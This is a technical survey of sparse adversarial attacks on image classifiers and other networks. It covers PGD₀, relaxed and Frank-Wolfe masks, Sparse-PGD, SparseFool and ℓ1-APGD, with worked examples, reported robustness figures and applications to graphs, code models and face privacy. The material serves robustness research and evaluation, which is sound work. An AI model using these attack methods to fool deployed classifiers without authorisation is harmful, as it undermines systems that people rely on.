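Beck and Eldar give an example with two variables, only one of which may be non-zero. The best solution is (0, −9/16), where f is about −5.06. A much worse candidate is (−1/12, 0), where f is about −0.08 and the slope in the second variable is 49/3. With L = 100, a step from this point would move the second variable by 0.163, which is more than 1/12 = 0.083, so the method leaves the point. With L = 250, the step would be only 0.065, so the method stays there. Beck and Eldar show that any L from 48.4 up to 196 leads to the best solution from every starting point. At L = 250 some starting points lead to the worse candidate, and at L = 500 more of them do.

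For L above the smoothness constant of f (48.4 here), they prove that f never increases from one step to the next and that any point the method converges to meets the condition. The best solution also meets it, but many others may too. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also presents the condition as necessary for the best solution.

Beck and Eldar also study a stricter test, which a solution passes only if exchanging one chosen entry for any other, with the new value chosen freely, would not improve the result. In an example with five variables and two allowed non-zero entries, three of the ten candidate sets pass the hard-thresholding condition at the relevant L, but only the best one passes the exchange test. On a small photograph with k = 20, the test would require trying 20 × 1,004 = 20,080 exchanges, each with its own search for a colour.

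Zhong and Liu say PGD₀ is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, instead keeps a running score for every location, including those it isn't currently changing.

### Limiting how far each pixel can move

To make the changed pixels less conspicuous, Croce and Hein also combine the ℓ0 limit with an ℓ∞ limit, so that the attack changes at most k pixels and moves each channel by at most ε. The same projection handles this with narrower ranges:

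l_ij = max(0, x_ij − ε) and u_ij = min(1, x_ij + ε)

This can change which pixels the projection selects. With ε = 0.2 in the three-pixel example, pixel 1 can reach only 0.7, so its saving drops from 0.16 to 0.12. Pixel 3's saving drops from 0.09 to 0.08. Pixel 2 already had room to move only 0.1, so its saving stays at 0.13. That is now the largest saving, so the projection returns (0.5, 1.0, 0.2).

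People notice a small change in a clear sky much sooner than in grass, so Croce and Hein's second version replaces the single ε for the whole image with a limit for each pixel based on local variation. For each channel, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and again over the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. For pixel i and channel j, σ_ij is the square root of the smaller of the two. A grey-scale pixel can then move by at most κσ_i, where κ is a constant. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.09, for example, σ_i is 0.3, and κ = 0.8 allows a move of 0.24. If the image doesn't vary at all in one of the two directions, σ_i is zero and the pixel can't change, which protects flat areas and straight horizontal or vertical edges.

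In colour images, the new value must be (1 + λ_i σ_ij) · x_ij, where all three channels share a single number λ_i between −κ and κ. The attack can therefore make the pixel lighter or darker but can't give it an arbitrary new colour. The projection finds the λ_i that brings each pixel closest to z, clips λ_i to its allowed range, computes the saving as before and keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest savings.

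*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) replaces the fixed k with a penalty λ for every changed channel. With step size 1/L, the attack keeps a change if the saving exceeds 2λ/L. In the original three-pixel example, a threshold of 0.10 would keep pixels 1 and 2. The attack starts with a high λ and lowers it until the model misclassifies the image. Zhu and colleagues argue that a preset k can lead to more changes than necessary.

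Local optima remain a problem. Their convergence guarantee covers only critical points, and they report that the attack sometimes gets stuck. They added a cap on how many new channels each stage can change and an extra phase that improves the values at the channels already chosen. In targeted attacks with ε = 0.05, these additions reduced the average number of changed channels from 223 to 168 on CIFAR-10 and from 16,343 to 2,889 on ImageNet, so the first choice of locations was evidently far from the best, especially on large images.

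### When hard thresholding has a guarantee

Iterative hard thresholding has strong guarantees in sparse regression, where the task is to recover an unknown vector w with at most s non-zero entries from measurements b = Φw + e. Here Φ is a known matrix and e is noise. The method minimises the squared error and keeps only the s largest entries after each step.

*Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008) proves that this works if Φ has a restricted isometry property with constant below 1/8 for vectors with up to 3s non-zero entries. Roughly, multiplying such a vector by Φ must change its squared length by less than an eighth. After t steps, the error is then at most

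2^(−t) · ‖w‖₂ + 5 · ‖e‖₂

Without noise, the bound halves with every step, and the method recovers both the right entries and their values. The condition ensures that no small group of columns of Φ closely approximates another, so a large gradient at an entry is good evidence that the entry belongs in the solution.

An attack on a neural network doesn't meet these conditions. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same effect on a network, which corresponds to nearly identical columns. The attacker is also trying to raise a loss rather than recover a hidden sparse vector. The squared error curves upwards in every sparse direction, so each set of entries has a single best solution, but an attacker minimises the negative of the loss, which curves downwards even for a linear classifier with cross-entropy. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so even the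 weaker results of Beck and Eldar, which need a gradient that changes gradually, don't strictly apply.

*Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) describes a weaker guarantee, which Jain and others proved in 2014. Hard thresholding that keeps s entries does at least as well as the best solution with some smaller number of entries, s′. For an attack, this would mean that PGD₀ with 20 pixels does at least as well as the best possible attack with, say, 5. But the proof again requires upward curvature in sparse directions, so it doesn't carry over to networks either.

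### The 2019 experiments

PGD₀ has no guarantee, so the only way to judge it is to compare its results with those of other attacks. Croce and Hein first tested it on two models that use Network in Network, a convolutional design from 2014. Their clean accuracies were 99.66% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 90.62% on CIFAR-10. The tests used 1,000 images, 20 iterations and 10 random restarts, with ten values of k up to 20.

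Their main comparison was CornerSearch, a black-box attack from the same paper. It tries each pixel at the eight extreme colours, ranks these single changes by their effect on the scores, and then tests random combinations, favouring the highest-ranked changes. PGD₀ was the strongest attack on MNIST from k = 4 upwards and came close to CornerSearch on CIFAR-10. PGD₀ took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one value of k, while CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds but covered all values of k in one run.

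A second test used other networks and 500 images, and included models with dense adversarial training. The robust accuracies were:

| Data and training | k | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 15 | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial | 15 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 adversarial | 15 | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 10 | 22.6% | 10.8% |
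| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial | 10 | 25.4% | 13.8% |

Running only PGD₀ would have suggested 60% robust accuracy for the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, although a successful 15-pixel attack existed for every image. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch failed on about half as many images as PGD₀ did, for both adversarially trained models.

PGD₀ also did poorly on larger images. On a ResNet-50 for a simplified version of ImageNet, with 50,176 pixels per image and k = 100, it broke 39.3% of 89 correctly classified images. CornerSearch broke 64.0%, and SparseFool, a white-box attack that limits the total size of the changes instead of their number, broke 49.4%. With so few images, the gap between PGD₀ and SparseFool could be partly chance, but the gap between PGD₀ and CornerSearch is too large for that. But CornerSearch took 953 seconds per image, compared with 13 for PGD₀.

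The limit based on local variation made attacks much harder. With k = 100 and κ = 0.4, the version of PGD₀ with this limit reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to 27.6%, whereas changing just ten pixels without the limit had reduced it to 7.0%. CornerSearch was weaker than PGD₀ under the same limit, leaving robust accuracy at 52.4%, but it mostly needed to change only a few pixels, while PGD₀ always changed all 100.

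## Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a continuous mask

PGD₀ decides after every step which k pixels stay changed, and a pixel that just misses the cut loses all its progress. A relaxation puts this decision off. Each mask entry can take any value between 0 and 1, and only the sum has to respect the budget:

0 ≤ m_i ≤ 1 for every location i, and Σ_i m_i ≤ k

The model still receives x + p ⊙ m, so a pixel with perturbation 0.8 and mask entry 0.3 changes by 0.24. Every yes-or-no mask that selects at most k locations meets these limits, and so does every average of such masks. The relaxed set is therefore convex, and PGD can shift weight gradually from one location to another.

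The gradient for a mask entry follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂m_i = Σ_j ( ∂L/∂δ_ij · p_ij )

The mask gradient is the slope of the loss at each channel multiplied by the amount the attack would add there. In the earlier example of the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), the loss rises by 4δ₁ + 7δ₂ + 3δ₃. If every value is at its upper limit, p = (0.5, 0.1, 0.8), the mask gradient is (2.0, 0.7, 2.4), which is the most each pixel can add to the loss. Pixel 2, on which PGD₀ got stuck with a short step, now ranks last.

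### The projection

A gradient step takes the mask to some point a, which may break the limits. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, derived the projection that brings it back. They put a price μ ≥ 0 on each unit of mask and minimise

Σ_i [ ½(m_i − a_i)² + μ·m_i ] − μk, with every m_i between 0 and 1

Each entry now has its own small problem, a parabola with its lowest point at a_i − μ. The solution is that point, clipped to the allowed range:

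m_i = min(1, max(0, a_i − μ))

If clipping alone brings the sum down to k or less, μ is 0. Otherwise μ must make the sum exactly k. The sum never rises as μ grows, so bisection finds μ by testing the middle of an interval, keeping the half that contains the solution, and repeating.

For a = (1.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and k = 2, clipping alone gives (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The sum is 2.5, which is more than k, so μ must be positive. It can't exceed 1.3, because every entry is 0 at that value.

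- μ = 0.65 gives a sum of 0.80, so μ is too high.
- μ = 0.325 gives 1.625, still too high.
- μ = 0.1625 gives 2.0125, slightly too low.

The search converges to μ = 1/6, which gives a projected mask of about (1, 0.63, 0.33, 0.03). About ten halvings give an accuracy of 0.001, however many locations there are.

The third entry keeps a value of 1/3, although only two locations can be selected in the end, and it can grow if its gradient stays high. The projection subtracts the same μ from every entry, so while the budget is fully used, an entry grows only if its gradient step is larger than μ. In the three-pixel example with k = 1, equal starting entries and a step size of 0.5, the mask moves to (0.4, 0, 0.6), then to (0.3, 0, 0.7), and after five steps reaches (0, 0, 1), which is the best choice.

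### Turning the mask back into locations

PGD often stops at a mask with fractional entries, and the attacker then has to round it. The simplest method sets the k largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. For the mask above, this selects locations 1 and 2.

Xu and colleagues instead treat the entries as probabilities. They draw many random binary masks, in which location i is 1 with probability m_i, discard those with more than k ones, and keep the one that works best on the model. With the mask above, 41% of draws select locations 1 and 2, 12% select 1 and 3, 24% select only location 1, and 23% exceed the budget. Twenty draws would include {1, 3} with a probability of about 92%, so the attacker would probably find that pair if it were the better one, whereas keeping the largest entries would never test it. Each draw requires one run of the model and no gradient.

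### The relaxation gap

Every yes-or-no choice of k locations is also a relaxed mask, so the best value over relaxed masks is at least as high as the best value over yes-or-no choices. The difference between these two values is called the relaxation gap.

In the four-pixel network, which has one hidden unit for each pair of pixels, the mask (½, ½, ½, ½) gives every unit an input of 1. All six units output 1, for a score of 6. No real pair scores more than 5, so the gap is 1. The best relaxed mask also doesn't rank the pixels, since all its entries are equal, so which two count as the largest depends on how the software breaks ties.

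Here the tie does no harm, because all pairs score 5. If we remove the units for {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the equal mask scores 4, and so do the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the relaxation is still exact. But the other four pairs score only 3, and an attacker who breaks the tie at random picks one of them two times out of three. Rounding can therefore lower the score even when the relaxation is exact. Drawing a few pairs at random would help, because at least one would almost certainly score 4.

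The problem doesn't arise if the loss is linear in the mask or curves upwards, because its maximum then lies at a corner of the relaxed set, and the corners are exactly the binary masks with at most k ones. A gap arises only when the loss has diminishing returns, as in these networks, where raising a unit's input above 1 gains nothing.

The relaxation can also succeed where simpler methods fail. In the network with pixels A to D, sorting and greedy selection both missed the best pair, B and C. When relaxed PGD starts from (½, ½, ½, ½), the units that A and D feed are already full, so only B and C have a positive gradient. With a step size of 0.4, the mask moves to (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3), then (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), then (0, 1, 1, 0), which selects B and C.

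The result depends on the starting mask, though. Greedy selection failed on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1·x₃ because pixels 1 and 2 have an effect only together. Relaxed PGD finds this pair if it starts from the mask (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), where the ReLU is already active. If it starts from a mask of zeros, only pixel 3 has a gradient, and the attack ends with the same result as greedy selection.

### A dense attack inside the relaxed problem

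Suppose k = 20 and every entry of the mask for a 32×32 image is 20/1,024, or about 0.02. The entries sum to 20, so this mask is allowed. A value p can be as large as 1, which would turn a black pixel white, so with this mask a black pixel can change by up to 0.02, or about 5/255. A mid-grey pixel can change by half as much, about 2.5/255.

That is a dense attack, somewhat weaker than one with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but dense changes of a few 255ths are often enough to fool a normally trained network. PGD on the relaxed problem may find such a change. Rounding then resets 1,004 pixels to their original colours and changes the other 20 by up to fifty times as much as before. The model never processed an image like this during the attack, so the loss PGD achieved is a poor guide to the loss on the rounded image.

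This would not matter if the margin were linear. Twenty full changes would then lower the margin about as much as 1,024 changes at a fiftieth of the strength if all pixels were equally useful, and more if the attacker picked the best twenty. The loss comes from curvature, because large changes to a few pixels may saturate units, as in the four-pixel network, while small changes spread over the image do not.

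The dense attack is weaker on larger images. For k = 200 on a 224×224 photograph, the equal mask lets each pixel change by only about 1/255.

### Graphs and programs

The relaxed mask is common outside image classification, where the attacker often has discrete changes to choose from. Xu and colleagues attack graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as users in a social network, using the edges that connect them. Each location in the mask is a pair of nodes, which the attacker can flip by adding a missing edge or removing an existing one. Since this is the only change possible at each location, the mask fully specifies the attack.

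A graph with 2,000 nodes has 1,999,000 such pairs. Xu and colleagues relax the choice for every pair, run PGD with the projection above and round the result by random draws. A mask entry of 0.3 at a missing edge gives the network an edge of weight 0.3, which it can compute with even though no unweighted graph contains such an edge. Xu and colleagues also attack a network that its owner retrains after each change. For this attack, they alternate steps on the mask with steps on the network's weights.

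Storing a gradient for every pair of nodes takes too much memory on large graphs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes PR-BCD, a method that samples a limited set of pairs and updates only their mask entries. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) calls relaxed attacks much better than greedy ones.

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) applies the relaxation to a network that predicts whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses. For a satisfiable formula, the attack can add or remove variables in the clauses as long as each clause keeps at least one term that a known solution makes true. The correct answer then provably stays the same, which is a much firmer guarantee than judging that an altered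 image still shows the same object.

An attack on a computer program needs both a mask and values. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attacks a model that reads the body of a function and predicts its name. The attacker may rename variables or insert harmless statements at no more than k sites. One relaxed vector is the mask, which selects the sites. Another represents the values by giving every possible word a weight at each site, and the weights at each site sum to 1.

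Because these experiments separate the choice of site from the choice of word, they show how much the locations contribute. The baseline picks the sites at random and optimises the words. The success rate is the share of correctly predicted name parts that the attack changes, measured on about 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions:

| Attack | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
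|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, optimised words | 19.9% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 33.2% |
| Optimised sites and words, in alternation | 23.2% | 43.5% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| The same with a smoothed loss | 30.3% | 51.7% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

Choosing the sites added 3 to 6 points for Python and almost nothing for Java at k = 5. Smoothing added more by averaging the loss over ten slightly shifted copies of the relaxed words, which evens out small bumps. The choice of words matters most here, since choosing both sites and words at random had no effect. One reason the choice of sites matters less may be that a function has few of them, so five random sites already cover a good part of it, whereas twenty random pixels cover only 2% of a small photograph.

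### Forcing the mask towards 0 and 1

Some attacks keep the continuous mask but add a condition that only binary masks can meet. A mask with n entries is binary exactly when it lies both in a box and on a sphere:

0 ≤ m_i ≤ 1 for every i, and Σ_i (m_i − ½)² = n/4

Inside the box, each term of the sum is at most ¼, so the total reaches n/4 only if every entry is 0 or 1. The sphere condition therefore rules out the equal mask (½, ½, ½, ½), whose total is 0 instead of the required 1.

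SAPF, a 2020 attack by Fan and others, uses this idea. Li and colleagues describe it as splitting the change into magnitudes and a binary mask and optimising both with a version of ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. ADMM keeps a separate copy of the mask for each condition. It updates one copy using the loss, keeps another in the box and keeps a third on the sphere. It updates the copies in turn and increases the penalty for differences between them.

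Projecting onto the box or the sphere alone is easy. To project (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) onto the sphere, the method moves it directly away from the centre until it reaches the sphere, at (1.19, 0.67, 0.33, −0.19). Projecting this onto the box gives (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0). The first and last entries are now binary, and the middle two have moved slightly closer to 1 and 0. But the sphere is not convex, so the method can end with a poor mask or with copies that still differ.

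SAPF did badly in tests by rival teams. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) reports that SAPF failed at every budget tried on ImageNet and took 1,142 seconds per image on average. Li and colleagues had more success with it on CIFAR-10, but their own attack was 25 times faster. SAPF has many settings, so it may do better when its developers run it.

Li and colleagues' own attack, AutoAdversary, sharpens the mask gradually instead. It computes the mask as

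m = σ(α · H(δ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. H is a small neural network that takes the current change δ and returns one number per channel. On CIFAR-10, the factor α grows from 0.1 to 100 during the attack. An output of 0.05 gives a mask entry of 0.501 at the start and 0.993 at the end, while an output of −0.05 gives a final mask entry of 0.007. Starting with a large α would amount to choosing pixels at random, because the mask would be fixed before the attack had learned anything.

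A penalty on the sum of the mask keeps it sparse, and the penalty grows while many entries are above ½. The attack must also train H along with the change itself, and H has 9.4 million weights for one small photograph.

### SAIF: moving towards a corner

Imtiaz and colleagues avoid the projection with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Their attack, SAIF, relaxes the mask as above, except that k counts colour channels, and limits every value to ε. Each iteration has three parts:

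1. Compute the gradients for the mask and the values.
2. Find the allowed mask z that would be best if the loss were linear. It has a 1 at the k entries with the most favourable gradients and 0 elsewhere. For the values, the best choice v is +ε or −ε, according to the sign of the gradient.
3. Move part of the way: m ← m + η(z − m) and p ← p + η(v − p).

The new mask is a weighted average of two allowed masks, so it stays within the limits. The fraction η is 1/√(t + 1) at iteration t, and the algorithm halves it if the loss doesn't improve. If the same k entries are selected every time and no halving occurs, the starting mask's share falls to 29% after one iteration, 12% after two and 6% after three. The mask stays spread over many entries if the selection keeps changing.

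Imtiaz and colleagues argue that projections worsen solutions by pushing them to the edge of the allowed set, while Frank-Wolfe steps stay inside it. This advantage is doubtful for the mask, because every actual choice of k locations is a corner of the allowed set.

In the reported experiments on ImageNet, with k = 100 channels and no limit on the size of the changes, SAIF fooled an Inception-v3 network on all 5,000 images. The best competing attack reached 38%, and PGD₀ with an added ℓ∞ limit reached 6%. On CIFAR-10, SAIF succeeded on 91.2% of images by changing a single channel of a single pixel, compared with 10.8% for SparseFool.

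The last result is hard to believe. The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues could change all three channels, and it succeeded on at most 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The networks differ, and an evolutionary search can miss solutions, but these hardly explain such a large gap. The published algorithm returns the relaxed mask without rounding it. If some masks were still fractional, their entries could have summed to 1 while covering many pixels, which would again be a hidden dense attack. This is only a guess, but it fits the small rise in success rate from 91.2% at k = 1 to 96.4% at k = 10.

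An independent test gave a consistent result. Zhong and Liu ran SAIF with k = 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and measured a robust accuracy of 3.2%. PGD₀ reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 0.4%.

### Sparse-PGD line by line

*Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) combines a binary mask with a continuous one. Its attack, Sparse-PGD, stores an unbounded real number m̃_i, called a logit, for each pixel i. The binary mask selects the k pixels with the highest logits. The model therefore only receives images with at most k changed pixels, and the attack needs no rounding at the end.

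The attack starts with random values p and random logits m̃, then repeats these steps:

1. Set m_i = 1 for the k pixels with the largest σ(m̃_i), and m_i = 0 for the rest.
2. Run the model on x + p ⊙ m. Stop if it misclassifies the image.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at this image.
4. Compute a score for each pixel: h_i = σ′(m̃_i) · Σ_j g_ij · p_ij.
5. Update the values: p ← Π(p + α · sign(g ⊙ m)), where Π clips them to the allowed range.
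6. Update the logits: m̃ ← m̃ + β · h / ‖h‖₂. Skip this if ‖h‖₂ is below 2 × 10⁻⁸.
7. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random logits.

Step 4 approximates the derivative of the mask with respect to the logits because the exact derivative is useless. A small change in a logit usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the exact derivative is usually zero, and it doesn't exist where two logits tie. Zhong and colleagues use the binary mask in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they compute the score as if the mask were σ(m̃), whose derivative is σ′(m̃) = σ(m̃)(1 − σ(m̃)).

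The score is the mask gradient from the plain relaxation, apart from the factor σ′. The product g·p estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched on a pixel outside the mask with its current value, or how much it would fall if the attack switched off a pixel in the mask. Both estimates assume that the slope at the current image holds over the whole change, which can be as large as the step from black to white.

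The factor σ′ is largest, at 0.25, where the logit is 0, and falls to 0.00005 at a logit of 10, so a logit far from 0 in either direction hardly changes any more. Step 6 skips the update when all pixels have such logits, since dividing by a tiny length would turn rounding errors into large steps.

Step 5 has two versions. The one above uses the projected gradient g ⊙ m, which is zero outside the mask, so only the k chosen pixels get new values. The other uses the unprojected gradient g ⊙ σ(m̃). Because the sigmoid is always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, this version in effect moves the value of every pixel by α, inside or outside the mask.

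The choice between the projected and unprojected gradient affects the scores. Suppose an unused pixel starts with a random value of −0.4, but the loss would rise if the pixel became lighter. Its score is negative, so its logit falls. The projected gradient leaves its value at −0.4, so the pixel may not be selected until the logits are randomized again. With the unprojected gradient, its value becomes positive after a few steps, which makes its score positive too.

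The projected version improves only the values the model receives. Zhong and colleagues say it is better at exploiting a given mask, while the unprojected version is better at exploring other masks. They recommend running both.

### One update by hand

This example uses four grey-scale pixels, with k = 2, α = 0.1 and β = 0.25. The third and fourth columns hold the current values and the gradient the attack has just computed.

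| Pixel | Logit m̃ | Value p | Gradient g | g·p | σ′(m̃) | Score h | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.043 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.244 | −0.015 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.34 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.071 | −0.43 |

Pixels 1 and 2 start with the highest logits, so the first mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The vector of scores has length 0.263. Each logit changes by its score divided by this length and multiplied by 0.25. For pixel 3, the change is 0.25 × 0.249 / 0.263 = 0.24. Its logit rises from 0.10 to 0.34 and overtakes that of pixel 2, so the next mask is (1, 0, 1, 0).

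With β = 0.1, pixel 3 would gain only about 0.09 per iteration and stay outside the mask at first. But unlike under PGD₀, it would keep these gains and, if the gradients stayed similar, enter the mask after two or three iterations.

The values change at the same time. The projected version sets p₁ to 0.5 and p₂ to −0.2 and leaves p₃ and p₄ unchanged. The unprojected version also sets p₃ to 0.6 and p₄ to −0.7.

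Pixel 2 loses its place partly because of its current value. The gradient is positive, so making pixel 2 lighter would raise the loss, but the attack is making it darker. Four more steps of 0.1 would correct the sign. The mask can drop a good location because its value still has the wrong sign, which is one reason new random logits help.

### Results and running times

Zhong and Liu compared the attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with k = 20. Each attack ran for 10,000 iterations or until its results stopped improving. The network below had undergone ℓ∞ adversarial training with ε = 8/255 and had a clean accuracy of 87.4%:

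| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SAIF | 40.4% |
| PGD₀ | 25.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 15.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.0% |

Of the 8,740 images that the network classified correctly, PGD₀ failed to break 2,520, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD failed to break only 900. The continuous mask alone can't explain this improvement, since SAIF also uses one and did worse than PGD₀. Unlike SAIF, Sparse-PGD tests real k-pixel changes at every iteration and escapes from stuck masks, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Zhong and Liu ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

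The projected version was better on all four networks with ℓ∞ training, but the unprojected version was slightly better, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, on three of the four with ℓ2 training. Several refinements from dense attacks, including momentum and adaptive step sizes, did not improve the results.

More iterations helped throughout the range Zhong and Liu tested, from 20 to 10,000. Sparse-PGD had its largest lead over the black-box attack Sparse-RS below about 1,000 iterations. This makes it practical for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly. For this training, Zhong and Liu use only 20 iterations and draw new logits after the mask has stayed unchanged for ten iterations instead of three, because restarting often would use up too much of a short run.

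They measured running times for 1,000 images on a network they had trained to resist sparse attacks. Few attacks on it succeed early, so most runs use all their iterations.

| Attack | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 42 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 45 |
| Sparse-RS | 59 |
| SparseFool | 92 |
| SAIF | 122 |
| CornerSearch | 604 |
| PGD₀ | 750 |

Sparse-PGD takes about 2.5 seconds per image. The PGD₀ runs here are much longer than Croce and Hein's, which makes PGD₀ look extremely slow.

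### The same mask for face privacy

*Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Sparse-PGD mask to protect people's photographs. Image generators can learn a person's face from a few photographs and then produce fake pictures of that person. The method alters the photographs before publication so that a generator trained on them fails to reproduce the face.

Their method changes 5% of the pixels, about 13,100 in a 512×512 photograph, and moves each channel by at most 0.05. It raises the variance in the output of the encoder, the part of the generator that compresses images, instead of a classifier's loss. As in Sparse-PGD, the forward pass selects the pixels with the k highest logits, and the backward pass uses the sigmoid's derivative. When the mask gets stuck, the method redraws the values as well as the logits. A penalty discourages clusters of changed pixels around the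 eyes, nose and mouth, where people would notice them.

Yang and colleagues also tested random locations. The similarity between generated faces and the real person was 0.07 with optimised locations and 0.68 with the same number of random ones, so choosing locations at random removed most of the protection. The test covered only ten people, and beating a random choice doesn't show that the chosen pixels are close to the best ones. Still, the locations mattered far more here than in the attacks on computer programs.

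## Replacing the count of changed pixels with a smoother measure

A relaxed mask still stores the choice of locations in variables of its own. Another family of attacks has no mask. These attacks work on the change δ directly and replace the count ‖δ‖₀ with a measure that responds to gradual changes. The count itself gives gradient steps nothing to follow, because shrinking an entry from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves it the same. The most common replacement is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes:

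‖δ‖₁ = Σ_i Σ_j |δ_ij|

### Why the ℓ1 norm favours few changes

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.6, and changing two pixels by amounts a and b lowers the margin by 3a + 2b. The attacker can reach the decision boundary by changing only the first pixel, with a = 0.2, or only the second, with b = 0.3. Any mixture of the two that reaches the boundary has a + b between 0.2 and 0.3, so minimizing a + b changes only the first pixel.

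Minimizing the Euclidean length instead gives a = 0.138 and b = 0.092. The first small change to a pixel adds almost nothing to the sum of squares, so the change is spread over every pixel with a non-zero gradient. Under the ℓ1 norm, each unit of change adds the same amount, so the attacker puts all of the change where the gradient is steepest.

The changes with |a| + |b| ≤ r form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where only one pixel changes. As r grows, the diamond first touches the line 3a + 2b = 0.6 at the corner (0.2, 0). A growing circle first touches the same line away from the axes, where both pixels change.

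Because pixel values are limited, the smallest ℓ1 norm doesn't always give the fewest changed pixels, even for a linear model. If the first pixel has room for only 0.1, the smallest ℓ1 norm is at a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, which changes two pixels. Changing only the second pixel, by 0.3, would also work. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm ranks pixels by gradient, regardless of how far each can change.

An ℓ1 limit also permits changes that are not sparse. A common limit on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 channel values, is 12. Within that limit, an attacker can change 12 values from 0 to 1 or change all 3,072 by about 1/255. The second option is a dense attack, like the one the relaxed mask permits.

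### SparseFool: treating the boundary as flat

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *SparseFool*, use the ℓ1 norm in a minimum-norm attack. They rely on the observation that the decision boundary of a deep network is often nearly flat close to an image. Each round has four steps:

1. Run DeepFool, a dense attack that looks for the nearest point on the boundary in Euclidean distance. Call this point x_B.
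2. Compute w, the gradient at x_B of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The flat surface through x_B at right angles to w stands in for the boundary.
3. Move the entry with the largest |w| until the image reaches this surface. If the entry hits its limit first, leave it there and move the next largest.
4. If the network still classifies the image correctly, start another round from the new image.

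In the two-pixel example, step 3 produces a = 0.1 and b = 0.15. In practice, the attack targets a point beyond the boundary, λ times as far away as x_B. With a larger λ, the attack needs fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

Step 3 has to keep pixel values within their limits while it runs. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool that ignored these limits fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were outside the limits. Clipping them afterwards cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping has little effect on a dense attack because few values exceed the limits.

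SparseFool fooled a normally trained ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image, with a median of 13 changed pixels and 0.69 seconds per image. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, with k raised until it succeeded, changed a median of about 2 pixels but took 167 seconds. Modas and colleagues accept that their solutions are often not the sparsest, but consider the speed worth the extra pixels.

### ℓ1-APGD: projecting onto both limits at once

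*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduces ℓ1-APGD, an attack that keeps ‖δ‖₁ within a fixed budget ε. Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto this limit and then clipped to the pixel range, which wastes part of the budget. For example, suppose the proposed changes are (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), ε = 0.8, and the first pixel has room for a change of only 0.3. Projection gives (0.55, 0.25, 0), and clipping then reduces the first change to 0.3, leaving 0.25 of the budget unused.

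- In two separate steps, the ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.35 from each change and replaces negative results with zero, giving (0.55, 0.25, 0). Clipping then gives (0.3, 0.25, 0), which uses only 0.55 of the 0.8.
- The joint projection subtracts 0.2 and clips, giving (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), which uses the whole budget.

For a proposed change v, the joint projection is

δ_i = clip( sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − λ, 0) )

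where clipping keeps x + δ between 0 and 1. The number λ plays the same role as the price μ in the mask projection, with ε in place of k. Croce and Hein prove that the two-step result never has a larger ℓ1 norm than the exact one and often has a smaller one, so the older attacks could not reach parts of the allowed set.

The pixel range also affects the best direction for a step. With the ℓ1 limit alone, the steepest step spends the whole budget on one channel value. But each value must stay between 0 and 1, so the best allowed step changes the values with the largest gradients first, moving each as far as it can go until the budget runs out. If the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by one half on average, and ε = 12 is enough to change about 25 of the 3,072 values.

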